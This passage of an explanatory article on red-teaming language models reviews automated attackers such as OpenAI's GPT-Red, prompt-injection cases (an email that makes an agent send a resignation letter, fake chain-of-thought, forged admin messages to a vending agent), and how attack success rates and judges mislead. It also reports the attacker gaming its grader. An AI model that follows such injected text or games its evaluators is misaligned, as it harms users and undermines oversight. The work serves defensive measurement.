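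Microsoft's PyRIT is a kit for building such loops. The tester chooses a target, an attack strategy, a scorer and any number of converters, which translate a prompt, encode it or turn it into an image or sound. The scorer can be a language model, Microsoft's content-safety service or the tester's own code, and it can return true or false, a point on a scale or a category. Dheekonda and colleagues complain that to use PyRIT well, testers need to know which attacks suit which targets and how to combine the converters.

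There is good evidence that feedback helps the attacker. Wallace and colleagues had a model use the same number of queries either for independent attempts or for a sequence in which it could read each result before trying again. The sequence succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. When a tester can run only a limited number of queries, how the tool uses them can therefore matter as much as how many it has.

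### An agent that assembles the test

Dreadnode, the security company where Dheekonda and colleagues work, uses an agent to choose and combine the parts of a test. The agent can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers. The operator types a goal in plain language, and the agent selects an attack, transformations and a scorer, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and reports the results. The operator can then ask for a different attack without describing the target again. Anyone who wants to check or repeat the test can read the script.

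In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues described a trial on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. It covered 68 goals, most of them requests for harmful content and some designed to draw out biased text. The agent ran TAP, Crescendo and a graph-based relative of TAP, with four transformations and with none. It completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries, in about three hours, without anyone writing code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

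That rate appears to count some refusals as successes. Their results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, so 59.5% of the attacks were full jailbreaks. The 85% matches the tool's 573 "findings", which are attacks that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the 152 that scored below 0.5 leaves 421, which equals the number of full and partial successes and gives a success rate of 62%. The same model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote and judged the attacks.

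The tool scored 80% of attacks as successful when it left the request unchanged, so most of the success did not depend on the large catalogue of transformations. Encoding the request lowered the rate to 75%.

Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can misread a goal or choose a poor strategy, that automated scorers make mistakes, and that no fixed catalogue covers every attack. They say the trial took three hours partly because it used a limited selection of goals and attacks, and they expect a full assessment to take days. They did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The trial shows that an operator can run a large test without programming. It gives much less support to the paper's claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours, because no human team did the same job.

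### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacker in an ordinary loop is a general-purpose model with instructions, and its weights don't change when attacks succeed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that successful kinds of attack become more likely. This requires a reward that a program can calculate, which is difficult to define for prompt injection because an attack's goal can be anything from leaking a file to producing a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generated rewards automatically because no single grader covered all the goals.

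By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, read the target's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. In one case, it wrote an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

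OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack like this may take tens or hundreds of steps, with no sign of success until the end. Like GPT-Red, this attacker had access to more of the target's reasoning than an outsider would, so its success rate may be higher than an outsider's would be with the same number of attempts.

### How GPT-Red learned

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which each side faces stronger opposition as the other improves. One round goes as follows:

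1. The training program picks a task, a defending model and a place for the attack, such as an email body, a search result or a banner on a web page. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and reads the results. It then submits one.
3. Code and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
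4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
5. The program updates both models.

Each environment has its own threat model. In a browsing task, for example, GPT-Red can edit the text of one website but can't change how the search tool works. The defender is also rewarded for finishing its task, because an agent that ignored every email would be safe from injection but useless.

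In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that a varied group of defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each model's weaknesses. Early in training, the attacker told the target to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced more elaborate "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own. In another exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing the range query by query.

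The attacker sometimes succeeded by exploiting the grader instead of the target model. In one task, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader recorded as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases.

### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

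Wallace and colleagues did not match GPT-Red and the human attackers for queries, time or cost. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 repeatedly before submitting an attack, while the human attacks came from the earlier contest. Contestants could also try an attack and read the response before asking for a verdict, but they divided 271,588 attempts among 13 models. GPT-5.1 joined only for the contest's last wave and received fewer attempts than any other model.

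The 13% is probably also an average over individual attacks, rather than the share of scenarios that people broke. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, and 109 in total against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI's copy may have used a different selection, but its paper describes the human result as an average success rate.

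Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from, is more informative than comparing it with people. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could query the target, so some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from the chance to experiment. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, which is good evidence that its training also helped. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

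Other evidence favours automation, with exceptions. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges and found success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. However, the 5.2% of users who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with, and manual testers were often faster on challenges that needed creative reasoning. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. OpenAI presents fake chain-of-thought as a novel discovery by an early version of GPT-Red, but human contestants also used it, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified among them.

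GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine, using a message with forged details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real agent, though few outside attackers would have a close simulation of their target.

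### What training against GPT-Red changed

The rates below, from Wallace and colleagues, include several tests of GPT-5.6 after its training on GPT-Red's attacks.

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks on GPT-5.1 | Over 95% |
| The same class of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Below 10% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections on GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |
| Fresh GPT-Red attacks in the copied contest, on GPT-5.6 | Below 4% |
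| Stored human attacks from the contest, on GPT-5.6 | 0% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training, on GPT-5.6 | About 11% to just under 50% |

The 0.05% failure rate (one in 2,000) covers only direct injections, which arrive in a chat message, from an attacker whose methods were used in the model's training. The last row reports a harder test. For part of it, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their evaluations.

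In the contest results, GPT-5.6 resisted every stored human attack, but GPT-Red could still find new attacks that worked in the same setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the remaining success rate is about 3.8%, at which many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 had become harder to attack without losing general ability or refusing legitimate requests more often. They say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on jailbreaks for forbidden content, so its low success rates are weaker evidence of safety in those areas.

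Outsiders can't re-run these tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. They can run other attackers on the contest's scenarios, since Dziemian and colleagues published the test environment, though without most of the successful attacks. Outsiders can't re-run the tests behind OpenAI's later findings either. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in simulations GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

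## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate estimates how often a particular kind of attacker would succeed against a particular system. For an image classifier, the estimate depends mainly on the perturbation budget and the strength of the attack. For a language model, it also depends on which requests the tester chose, how many tries each request got and how the judge scored the replies.

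### Robustness curves

For each test image x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label. If the classifier already mislabels the unaltered image, r(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

R(ε) = share of test images with r(x) > ε.

R(0) is ordinary accuracy. R can't rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The attack success rate comes from the same curve. Among the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, it is

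(R(0) − R(ε)) / R(0).

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is only one point on the curve, and which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the budget. Suppose that fooling one classifier takes a change of 4 steps on the 0–255 scale for every image, while fooling another takes 1 step for half the images and 7 for the rest. At a budget of 2 steps, the first has 100% robust accuracy and the second has 50%. At 5 steps, the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. The average smallest change needed, which Foolbox uses as its summary, is 4 steps for both. That average equals the area under the curve, so it can't distinguish curves that have the same area but different shapes.

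Every classifier's curve also has to fall eventually. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker at ε = 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% if there are ten equally common classes. The curve shows how small an ε is enough to lower the classifier's accuracy.

### Upper and lower bounds

When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone with the classifier can confirm it by running the classifier once. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured robust accuracy curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

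A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image can alter its label. It calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong one. If that bound is above zero, no attack within the budget can change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A tiny network shows why such proofs are hard. An attacker can change one input by δ, anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons, one receiving δ and the other −δ. Each neuron passes on positive values and turns negative values into zero, and the margin is 1.5 minus both outputs. A fast verifier bounds each neuron separately, so it allows both to output 1 at once, which no δ can produce. Its minimum margin is therefore 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and because this is negative, it can't certify the label.

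The label is still safe, because the two neurons can never both output 1. When δ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and when δ is negative, the first one does. A slower verifier that checks these two cases separately finds a margin of at least 0.5 in each, which completes the proof. But each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons can produce more than a million.

On larger networks, a verifier may leave some images undecided. If attacks break 400 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves 450 safe, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, and the gap comes from the 150 undecided images. A linear classifier with two classes has no gap, because the largest possible shift in its score is exactly ε‖w‖₁, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. A proof covers only the stated budget and norm, so it gives no guarantee for a photograph rotated by a few degrees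 if the rotation changes some pixels by more than the budget.

### What the rate estimates for a language model

Because a tester can't try every wording of a request, Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as a statistical estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial. A trial might find that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients will do. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other wouldn't be useful, even with more patients in the trial.

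Their version of a threat model has three parts:

- The success criteria state which replies count as real violations, as an ideal expert would decide.
- The distribution of goals states which harmful requests the result should cover and how common each one is.
- The conditions state what the attacker knows, can access and can spend.

The tester also needs a rule for combining tries, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 replies succeeds. Together, these choices define α, the probability that the attacker achieves a goal drawn from the distribution. Nobody can observe α directly, so the tester estimates it with a measured rate, using a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution and an imperfect judge in place of the ideal expert.

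Two attack success rates may not be comparable because they estimate different quantities, or because at least one estimates its quantity badly. Accuracy alone doesn't make a rate useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who defines an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

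### One try against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token. It had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-guided search.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was produced. Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps and then sampled one reply per request.

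If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. Repetition alone turns a 1% chance per try into a 98% success rate. The published figures therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts worked.

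They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model easier to jailbreak. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

Raising the temperature can increase the best-of-49 rate without changing the single-reply rate. In an extreme example, a model at a low temperature might always comply with 20 of the 100 requests and always refuse the other 80, so both rates would be 20%. At a high temperature, it might comply with each request one time in five. The single-reply rate would still be 20%, but the best-of-49 rate would be 1 − 0.8⁴⁹, or more than 99.99%. The measured results were less extreme but moved in the same direction, as more requests went from practically no chance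 of success to a small one. On the smaller 7B version of the model, the single-reply rate also rose with temperature, so the settings had some effect there even without repeated sampling.

Testers can measure this spread by repeating each attack. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues ran 384 attacks 50 times each against an application built on GPT-4o (*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, 2025). One group of attacks almost never worked, while others worked often. Trying each attack once gives about the same average success rate but can't reliably separate the two groups. The researchers then showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and had it improve the attack generator's instructions. This worked better than using pairs from single tries. GPT-4o also wrote and judged the attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that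 repeating attacks is useful than of how vulnerable the application was.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per request but the unaltered request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues later gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success.

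The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But the result shows that anyone who invents a new jailbreak should first check that it beats simple repetition.

A temperature of 2.0 is high, and some services don't let users set it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. When the model answered each request once, all three of their judges gave a success rate of 0%. When it answered each request 100 times, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%. One author read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%.

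The judge that gave 80% was the classifier released by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used for their 83%. The 83% probably includes some false successes too, though the requests and temperatures differed. Even at 42%, the experiment shows that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

The number of tries can also change which attack appears stronger. On Vicuna, another open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in a layered science-fiction story, with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request, and rewording scored 64% with up to 25 replies. With up to five replies for each attack, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording 16%. Reducing rewording's limit from 25 replies to five also reduced its starting points from five to one, so the number of replies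 may not explain the whole reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, much as a robustness curve plots accuracy against ε. Attacks that use the same number of replies can still require different amounts of computation, since some also need other models or gradient calculations. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

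### Repeated attacks on an agent

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), studied repeated attacks on agents in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. In each scenario, the agent encountered a prompt injection while working on an ordinary task.

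Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance of success in every case, nearly all cases would have had at least one success in 25 attempts. The observed 80% means that the chance of success varied widely between cases, and that in some cases every attempt or nearly every one failed.

The average also combined attacks of very different severity. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The data theft succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which is also dangerous. A company deciding what to fix would need the success rate for each task.

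The attacker's preparation mattered even more than repetition. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the same agent's model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used during development. The 11% rate therefore applies only to an attacker who uses existing methods.

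As with attack bundling, the right number of tries to allow in a test depends on whether the attacker can practise in private. An attacker who emails a company's agent may get only a few chances before someone notices. For that company, a best-of-1,000 rate would overstate the danger, and a single-try rate could understate it.

### Requests that break no rule

An attack success rate can mislead, even when the tester counts tries correctly, if the requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests on the first try, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

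Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of these rates are high because the prompts include questions a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. The adult-content category, for example, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

They then checked all ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular groups. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one request, which Llama 3 had refused in the example outputs. Complying with two others clearly would not have broken it, and the remaining seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* write campaign material, without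 naming a candidate or an audience. Llama 3 replied to one of these by asking for more details.

Nine of the ten requests in this category did not clearly break OpenAI's policy, so the data don't support the claim that jailbreaks got around the company's ban. Chu and colleagues based that claim on success rates above 80% for the category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Differences in how requests are written can also distort comparisons between categories. If the hate-speech requests are blunt and the political ones mild, a model will appear weaker on politics because it is more likely to comply with mild requests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such comparisons make sense if the requests in each category reflect what users ask. The rates then measure how often the model breaks each rule in normal use, though not which rule is easiest to break.

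### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it counts as successes.

Suppose that a share α of replies are real successes. The judge counts TPR · α of all replies correctly as successes. The other replies make up a share 1 − α, and the judge wrongly adds FPR · (1 − α). The expected rate is therefore

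TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally weak models can get different scores. Suppose α is 0.5 for both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On model A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On model B, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Model B looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

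False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks really succeed (α = 0.01) and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 0.009 + 0.0495, or about 5.9%. That is almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the reported successes are real. If the judge stays the same while developers make their models harder to attack, false positives therefore make up a growing share of the reported successes.

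Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

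Nguyen and colleagues found equally large differences between attacks. They ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The other two were the classifier from Huang and colleagues and Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published judge. The table gives average success rates in percent for five of the attacks.

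| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewording | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

The translation attack translates a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the reply back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request. These replies contain no refusal, so the simplest judge counts them as successes.

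Qwen3-30B is not a neutral reference either. Nobody had checked its accuracy at this task, and it had generated the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first when Qwen3-30B was the judge. The ranking of target models varied less between judges than the ranking of attacks, since attacks on Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three judges.

### Correcting for the judge

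If a tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example with rare successes, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.01, the true success rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a sample of replies that people have labelled (a calibration set).

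Small errors in those estimates can make the corrected rate very inaccurate. If the true FPR is 0.05 but the tester estimates 0.04, the corrected rate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If the tester estimates 0.06, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. For a model that rarely fails, the tester may therefore need a large number of human labels to learn anything more precise than that the rate is low.

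The formula also needs a judge that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If TPR and FPR are close, the denominator is small and magnifies every error. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

Using the same judge error rates for several models reduces the amount of labelling needed, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The Claude results show that this assumption can fail, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack, which requires labelling replies from all of them.

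### How accurate are the judges?

Judge errors were a serious problem in vulnerability scanners in 2024. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four language models. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in a test of garak.

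Some of the mistakes were simple. A garak detector checked for "ANTI-DAN:" at the start of a reply and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. A Giskard rule counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the reply expressed willingness to produce unethical content. Language-model judges also made mistakes. One reply contained both a refusal and the forbidden instructions, and PyRIT's judge identified the instructions but still recorded a refusal.

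The scanners also used different prompts. Garak reported that 55% of jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o succeeded, compared with 48.6% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 7.8% for Giskard. A company's impression of GPT-4o would have depended heavily on which scanner it ran. All four tools have changed since then, so these figures don't describe the current versions.

More recent judges do better on ordinary test sets. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two collections of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first collection and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JADES's developers built the first collection, but JADES also came first on the second, which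 a rival team built.

High agreement with human labels can be misleading when most attacks fail. On the second collection, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. But only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with them 78% of the time. About a third of the successes the JailbreakBench judge reported were actually failures.

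Repeated tries magnify the effect of false positives, because one mistake by the judge on any reply is enough to count a goal as achieved. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 tries each, even if every reply were harmless. At 5.8%, the JADES rate on the first collection, the figure would be about 95%. These calculations assume the mistakes are independent and the rate is the same for every kind of reply. A judge probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, so the real effect should be smaller. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single replies may not be accurate enough for a best-of-50 test.

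*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models and kept only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. The paper itself swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

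This doesn't contradict Mu's results. Filtering had removed the replies that the first judge correctly marked as failures, leaving many that other judges were also likely to misclassify. The near-chance result therefore doesn't show how well these judges perform on typical replies. It is more relevant to attacks that generate thousands of replies and report the one that a judge scores highest. One such attack, Best-of-N, had the highest success rate in one comparison before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

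One correction multiplies the attack success rate by the share of replies the judge flagged as harmful that really are. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed. Adding judges is not a reliable fix, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

The researchers' more practical advice is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are really harmful, the chance that the attack has produced at least one harmful reply is 30% with one flagged reply and 97% with ten independent ones.

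### Finding a flaw without measuring a rate

Many of these problems disappear if the tester only wants to know whether a flaw exists. One confirmed case disproves a claim that an agent never leaks passwords, and it gives the developer something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of testing from their criticism, because it can reveal unexpected failures without measuring how common they are. Judge error is also easier to handle, since a person can read one transcript carefully but not 100,000.

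In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, and the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. One genuine success against each model is enough to establish the first finding. Ranking the models also requires similar effort against each of them, but the contestants attacked some models more often than others.

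## How can anyone tell whether the tool itself works?

If an attack tool fools a classifier on only 5 of 100 images, the classifier may be robust, or the tool may be bad at finding adversarial examples. No one can tell which from the success rate alone. An attack can fail because of a missing line of code, a step size that is too small or a gradient that doesn't help the search, often without any error message.

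### The DeepSec dispute

An early attempt to compare attacks and defences on a large scale shows how much can go wrong. *DeepSec: A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019) rewrites 16 attacks and 13 defences to fit a single interface and compares them.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of DeepSec's attacks and one of its defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, DeepSec's fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DeepSec's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, whereas earlier work had reported 100%. CleverHans already contained correct versions of both attacks, but DeepSec's developers had not compared their code with it.

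Even correct code would have given misleading results, because the developers made adversarial examples for an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones. They described this as white-box testing, but it measured whether the examples transferred from one network to another. An attacker who has a defended network's weights would attack that network directly.

The comparison between attacks was also unfair because DeepSec's developers calculated each success rate only over images that already fooled the undefended network. There were 134 such images for the one-step attack and 1,000 for its stronger, repeated version. The one-step attack therefore appeared more effective, with a rate of 39% against 16.3%, even though it had about 52 successes and the repeated attack had 163.

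DeepSec reported its results without error bars. When Carlini ran its fast gradient attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

An attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. This should have raised suspicion before anyone read the code, because a working attack should do at least as well when larger changes are allowed.

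In the GitHub discussion that Carlini (2019) started, the DeepSec team replied that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. They added that users could run the platform's attacks directly on most defended models. They were right about the lack of proof, but that doesn't justify describing replayed attacks as white-box tests when it was possible to attack most of the defended models directly.

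### Six ways an attack can fail

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tried to replace this kind of inspection with automatic checks. They described six ways a gradient attack can fail and defined a warning sign for each.

The gradient may be unusable because some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, and others produce scores so extreme that the computed gradient rounds to zero. The check flags an image if its gradient is zero or computing it causes an error. To get around a step like JPEG compression, the tester runs the image through the real defence but calculates the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. Compression changes an image only slightly, so this gradient is often good enough.

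A gradient can also exist but be too noisy to follow. This happens if a defence adds randomness, or if its output jumps between nearly identical images. The check compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, with a maximum of 1.

If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.8 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.4. The check flags any value of 0.1 or more. Two noisy defences in the study scored 0.41 and 1.00, while the other networks scored close to zero. The usual fix is to average the gradient over many random versions of the image or the defence.

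An attack that works can still report a failure if it returns the last image it reached instead of the best one. The program detects this by checking whether any earlier image in the run fooled the classifier when the final one didn't.

Some attacks stop too early. The check for this tracks the best loss so far and measures what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the best loss improved by 4 over the whole run and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the share is 5%. A share of 1% or more means the attack was probably still making progress. Stopping early can also distort rankings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 models under 15 attacks and found that the number of iterations could change which of two defences looked more robust. It recommended plotting accuracy against the number of iterations or queries as well as against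 the perturbation budget.

A test can also mislead if it attacks a simplified copy of the defence. If a defence has a part that is hard to attack, such as a separate detector that rejects suspicious images, a tester may leave it out and hope that images that fool this simplified copy also fool the full defence. An image that fools only the copy is a sign of this problem. Fixing it requires an attack that takes every part of the defence into account, and designing one usually requires a person who understands how the defence works.

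Finally, an attack can get stuck in a region where no small step improves the loss. To test for this, Pintor and colleagues remove the limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker can then replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If the attack still finds none, it failed for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

Testers check for unusable or noisy gradients on a few images before a full run, because either problem would make the run pointless. They look for the other failures afterwards, then fix the attack and repeat it on the affected images.

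### Re-testing seven defences

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. They repeated each original test on 100 images, then repaired the attack and ran it again. They also tried the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

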